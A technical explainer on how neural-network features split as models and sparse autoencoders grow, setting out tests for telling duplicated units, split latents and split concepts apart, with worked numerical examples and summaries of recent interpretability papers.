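Some broad concepts become easier to detect in larger models. *Beyond Language* (2026) tested 18 concepts in five models, expressing each one in different forms such as ordinary language and mathematical notation. The correlation between the similarity of a model's representations and the concepts they expressed rose from 0.10 to 0.20 with model size, but the correlation with form was still higher, at about 0.43 to 0.53. Factors other than size also mattered. A probe that had to recognise concepts across forms was right 60.3%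 of the time for Mistral-7B but only 53.9% for the slightly larger Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

Larger models could therefore add finer distinctions and still become better at representing what different expressions of a concept have in common.

### A lost neuron and a lost concept

A larger model may still represent capitals even if it lacks the single unit for them that a smaller model has. It may instead have separate units for abbreviations, constants and shouting, in which case a linear probe can add up their activations and recognise capitals as well as it could in the smaller model. A probe can also succeed if the model spreads the concept over hundreds of units, none of which is dedicated to it. A low score for the best single unit therefore shows only that no one unit matches the label.

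Larger models do not appear to lose easy distinctions when probes have no limit on k. *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (2025) compares a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to one with 70 billion. Classifiers trained on the two models' activations did about equally well on the easier tasks, but those trained on the larger model's activations did better on harder tasks, such as difficult analogies.

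A successful probe may not prove much, though. A language model has to encode the current token, so a probe with enough units could probably recognise capitals in a model of any size, perhaps just by learning a list of capitalised tokens. Shi and colleagues therefore treat a successful probe as support for only a weak claim about a feature, and reserve stronger claims for experiments that change the feature and measure the effect on the model's behaviour.

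Gurnee and colleagues did such an experiment with units that recognise French. Setting one unit to zero raised the prediction error on French text by an average of 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The larger model has about 44 times as many units, and the effect was 40 times smaller. A large model can have a unit for French and barely depend on it, presumably because other units carry much of the same information. A sparse probe may leave out those other units, because once it includes one good unit for French, adding another with the same information hardly improves its score.

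## Tests that tell the three kinds of splitting apart

Several units for French in a large model could be copies of one another, narrower replacements for a broad unit, or unrelated units that each carry some information about French. A researcher can narrow this down by looking at their weights, the inputs on which they are active and the effect of merging them. In clean cases, the three kinds of splitting look like this:

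| | Duplicated units | Split latents | Split concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the parts are | In one hidden layer | In a wide SAE; the broad latent is in a narrower SAE of the same network | In a larger model; the broad part is in a smaller model |
| Directions | Collinear incoming weights, with biases in the same ratio | Similar but distinct decoder directions | Not directly comparable between models |
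| When they are active | Together | Rarely together | Rarely together, and between them on the inputs that activated the broad part |
| Effect of merging | Output stays the same | Reconstruction gets worse | Combined, they should respond like the broad part |

### Merging two parts into one

Take two copies with the same incoming weights and bias, and with outgoing weights of 0.3 and 0.7. Together they compute

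0.3·σ(w·x + b) + 0.7·σ(w·x + b) = σ(w·x + b)

A single unit with an outgoing weight of 1 can replace duplicated neurons whose outgoing weights sum to 1, without changing the output for any input. If ReLU copies have incoming weights of different lengths, the researcher first rescales those weights to the same length.

Now take two latents whose decoder directions have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, which is an angle of about 37°. They are equally active and never fire together. The best single replacement points halfway between them, about 18° from each. When one of the latents has an activity of 10, the merged latent can reproduce 9.49 of it, which leaves an error of length 3.16. In squared terms, it keeps 90 out of 100. For a cosine similarity c, the share of squared activation that survives is

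(1 + c)/2

so merging loses 10% at c = 0.8, 2.5% at c = 0.95 and 25% at c = 0.5.

An average can hide a large loss in a rare latent. If one of the two latents accounts for 99% of the squared activation, the best merged direction is almost the same as that latent's own, and the overall loss is only 0.4%. But the rare latent loses more than a third of its squared activation, so it's better to calculate the loss for each latent separately.

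A small loss also doesn't prove that two latents are copies. If they have the same direction but fire on different inputs, merging them doesn't increase reconstruction error, but the merged latent no longer distinguishes those inputs. Two perpendicular latents that are always active in the same proportion can also merge without loss, because their sum always points the same way. So the merging test is informative only when combined with the latents' directions and a count of how often they fire together.

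### Coverage and overlap

Parts in different models can't be merged, but a researcher can check whether the finer parts together respond to the same text as the broad one. In an invented example, two models process the same million tokens. In the small model, a latent for capitals fires on 10,000 of them. In the large model, latents for abbreviations, constants and shouting fire on 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 tokens. Exactly two of these latents fire on 300 tokens, and all three never fire together, so at least one fires on 9,700 tokens. Of these, 9,300 are among the small model's 10,000.

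- Coverage is 9,300 out of 10,000, or 93%.
- Overlap is 300 out of 9,700, or about 3%.
- Spill, the share of the finer latents' tokens on which the broad latent was silent, is 400 out of 9,700, or about 4%.

A split concept should produce this pattern. If the overlap were 90%, the three latents would look more like copies, or like parts of one feature that the model spreads over several latents. If the coverage were 50%, they would account for only half of what the broad latent did.

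Coverage is easy to inflate because hundreds of latents for individual words could together cover most capitals. To avoid this, the researcher can choose a few latents using half of the text and measure their coverage on the other half. The large model might still have a broad latent for capitals, in which case it has added finer distinctions without losing the coarse one.

Passing the coverage test doesn't show that the broad latent represented a single concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a latent for "bank" that splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. These two latents would pass the test, but they separate unrelated meanings of a word.

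The test compares when latents fire because raw activations can differ even if the features are identical. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) describes simulations of two systems that had the same features but mixed them into their units at random. When there are far fewer units than features, the alignment of the raw activations is roughly the number of units divided by the number of features. Two systems with 500 units and 10,000 shared features would have an alignment of about 0.05.

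### Changing one size at a time

The coverage test can't show whether the model or its separately trained dictionary caused a split. The most important control is to change the dictionary and the model separately as well as together. If a narrow SAE on the small model has one latent for capitals, the researcher trains a wide SAE on the small model and both a narrow and a wide SAE on the large model, each with several seeds.

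| Small model, wide SAE | Large model, narrow SAE | Large model, wide SAE | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three latents | One latent | Three latents | The wider dictionary split the latent |
| One latent | Three latents | Three latents | The concept split in the larger model |
| One latent | One latent | Three latents | Unclear: the large model may have finer features that only a wide SAE finds |

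If someone had trained only the first and last of the four SAEs, all three rows would look the same.

A third setting is the number of latents that may be active at once. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used SAEs with 16,384 latents, 20 of them active per token, for all ten of its language models, which varied greatly in size. *ScopeSAE* (2026) instead raises the number of active latents in proportion to the length of the activation vectors. It reports that the number of features grows with model size, but the changing setting may have contributed to that growth. Either choice can affect the results, so a split that appears under both is better evidence of a change in the model.

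### Partial matches between latents

The tests so far give a yes-or-no answer on whether there is a match. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, propose a graded answer instead. They start from the similarity between the latents' decoder directions, between their activations on the same text, and between the changes in the model's output when each latent is removed.

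The similarity of two latents' directions does not determine whether they fire together or affect the output in the same way. If one latent fires on weak values of a feature and another fires on strong ones, they have the same direction but never fire together. Two latents with perpendicular directions may fire together every time. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.98 can have opposite effects on the output if the rest of the model responds only to the difference between them.

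Similar effects alone don't show whether latents have split. Suvorikova and colleagues show that when the output depends linearly on the activations, causal similarity equals activation similarity times the cosine between the two directions' effects. Latents that never fire together therefore have zero causal similarity, even if they have the same effect on the output.

Their own method is a form of optimal transport, a technique for moving quantities from one set of places to another with the smallest total penalty. Each latent has a weight equal to its share of the SAE's total squared activation. A transport plan assigns all the weight in one SAE to latents in the other, and the penalty is larger when the paired latents have less similar activations. An extra term spreads the assignments slightly to make the plan easier to calculate.

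Suppose a broad latent splits into three that carry 60%, 30% and 10% of its squared activation. A fixed similarity threshold could reject the smaller ones, but the transport plan divides the broad latent's weight among all three in the same proportions. In absorption, where a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's squared activation, the plan assigns that share to the specific latent.

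Both results rest on idealised models that include only the latents involved. In the splitting model, the weights alone determine the 60%, 30% and 10% figures, however dissimilar the latents are, so a researcher still has to check how similar they are. In a full dictionary, other latents also compete for the same weight.

The experiments compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. In one pair of 64-latent SAEs, trained on a tiny model of children's stories, one latent in each SAE responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan assigned 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but that was only 54.76% of the second's weight. The first latent therefore corresponds to roughly half of the second, which a yes-or-no match would miss.

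Suvorikova and colleagues also tested SAEs with 3,072 and 6,144 latents on three larger models, including GPT-2 small. The least active latents, which together had 10% of the squared activation, accounted for 28–40% of the mismatch between seeds. The paper doesn't match SAEs of different widths or models of different sizes, so its account of splitting remains untested on latents known to have split.

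### Broad latents that disappear and return

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* is about which features should reappear if a network has a true list of them. It assumes that each representation is a sum of at most K "atomic" features from that list. If the features occur in enough combinations, no well-behaved dictionary can reproduce the representations exactly with fewer than K active features, and a well-behaved dictionary smaller than the true list will sometimes need at least 2K.

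The paper's central theorem, the recovery principle, concerns SAEs too narrow to represent every atomic feature. With a suitable limit on active latents, such an SAE should find the most common atomic features, and a wider one should keep them and add rarer ones. The formal guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to 1/i², the number of guaranteed features grows only with the square root of the width. In the paper's simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

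The theory also predicts that a wide enough SAE will have latents for both a parent and its children, whereas Dorrell proved that an optimal dictionary can't contain both a parent and a strictly nested child. The two results use different objectives. Dorrell's loss penalizes activity. The recovery principle limits the number of active latents and then counts only reconstruction error, so there is no reward for using fewer latents than the limit. The recovery principle also assumes that the strengths of parent and child vary enough that a single latent can't reproduce both.

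The paper tests these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every wider SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Matching by activation gave 60% for one model and 66% for the other. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation.

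The most useful result for telling the kinds of splitting apart concerns text that begins with the letter "a". The table shows, for one of the models, how often a latent detected each two-letter beginning.

| SAE width | Latent | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | Broad | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | Broad | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | Narrow, one per beginning | – | 87% | 89% | 78% |
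| 131,072 | Broad | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| 131,072 | Narrow, one per beginning | 87% | 75% | 80% | 77% |

At a width of 2,048, the narrow latents fill most of the gaps in the broad one. The broad and narrow latents must overlap on at least 23% of the "ap" cases, because 34% and 89% add up to 123%. Comparing directions alone would not reveal the gaps, and would probably count the broad latent as unchanged, because it points mostly along the same "a" direction at widths of 512 and 2,048.

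The broad latent's recovery at the largest width can't be credited to width alone, because the limit on active latents also rose from 32 to 128. The limit was 32 at widths of both 512 and 2,048, so widening the dictionary did cause the gaps at that limit. But when the narrower SAEs were also allowed 128 active latents, the dip disappeared. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* concludes that splitting may mainly result from too tight a limit.

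Whether split latents have similar directions may also depend on these settings. Among the latents that best detected an initial "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 at a width of 32,768 to 0.008 at a width of 131,072, where the limit on active latents was also twice as high.

### Near-copies, gaps and reversed units

An SAE can contain latents that look like duplicated units. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines clusters of more than three latents with similar directions. In a GPT-2 SAE, the typical cluster had 2.2 times as many latents as dimensions needed to explain 80% of its variance. In a Mistral-7B SAE, the ratio was 1.7. These latents could be near-copies that fire together or split latents that fire on different inputs, and their directions alone don't distinguish the two cases.

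The formal definitions of a split make split latents harder to tell from copies. Both Jin and colleagues and Suvorikova and colleagues describe an ideal split as latents that have the same direction but fire on different inputs, so only those inputs distinguish the latents from copies.

Near-copies also distort experiments that remove latents one at a time, because the remaining copy still represents part of the concept. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) recommends reporting how similar each latent is to its nearest neighbour. The median cosine similarity was 0.272 in a Gemma Scope SAE, compared with 0.207 and 0.122 in two SAEs trained for the study.

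Absorption can make coverage look worse than it is. In the invented example, the three finer latents missed 700 of the tokens that activated the capitals latent. Suppose 500 of these were "NASA", and the large model's SAE has a separate "NASA" latent that has absorbed the information about capitals. Including that latent would raise coverage from 93% to 98%. Researchers can find such cases with a probe for the concept, as Chanin and colleagues did for first letters.

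A search for duplicates can miss reversed ReLU units unless it ignores the sign of the weight vector. SAEs have a similar problem with quantities that are nearly always present. Dorrell discusses pairs of latents in Gemma 2 SAEs that have opposite directions and fire on 10–50% of inputs. The two latents in each pair represent the positive and negative halves of one quantity, and the pairs disappear if latents can take negative values. These latents are neither copies nor narrower versions of a broad latent.

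### Thresholds that decide the answer

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) counts a latent as split if it has more than one match in a larger dictionary, where a match is a cosine similarity above 0.5. The results were similar for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7. But two copies of the same latent in the larger dictionary would also count as two matches, so this test can't distinguish splitting from duplication at any threshold.

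Results for hidden units also depend on thresholds. Martinelli and colleagues can reduce reconstruction error by changing how large and how well aligned a cluster must be, but this leaves more surplus units. Moderate changes to these thresholds made little difference.

For first letters, *Tree SAE* (2026) uses Chanin and colleagues' rule that a second latent must raise the F1 score by more than 0.03 to count as a split. It also requires an F1 score above 0.4 before a latent counts as representing a letter. Suppose two latents never fire on the wrong letter and together fire on every correct case. The letter counts as split if the second latent adds 6% of the cases, which raises the score by 0.031, but not if it adds 5%, which raises the score by 0.026.

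The second threshold can hide a much larger split. If ten latents each fire on a tenth of the words that start with S, each has an F1 score of 0.18, and none of them counts as representing the letter.
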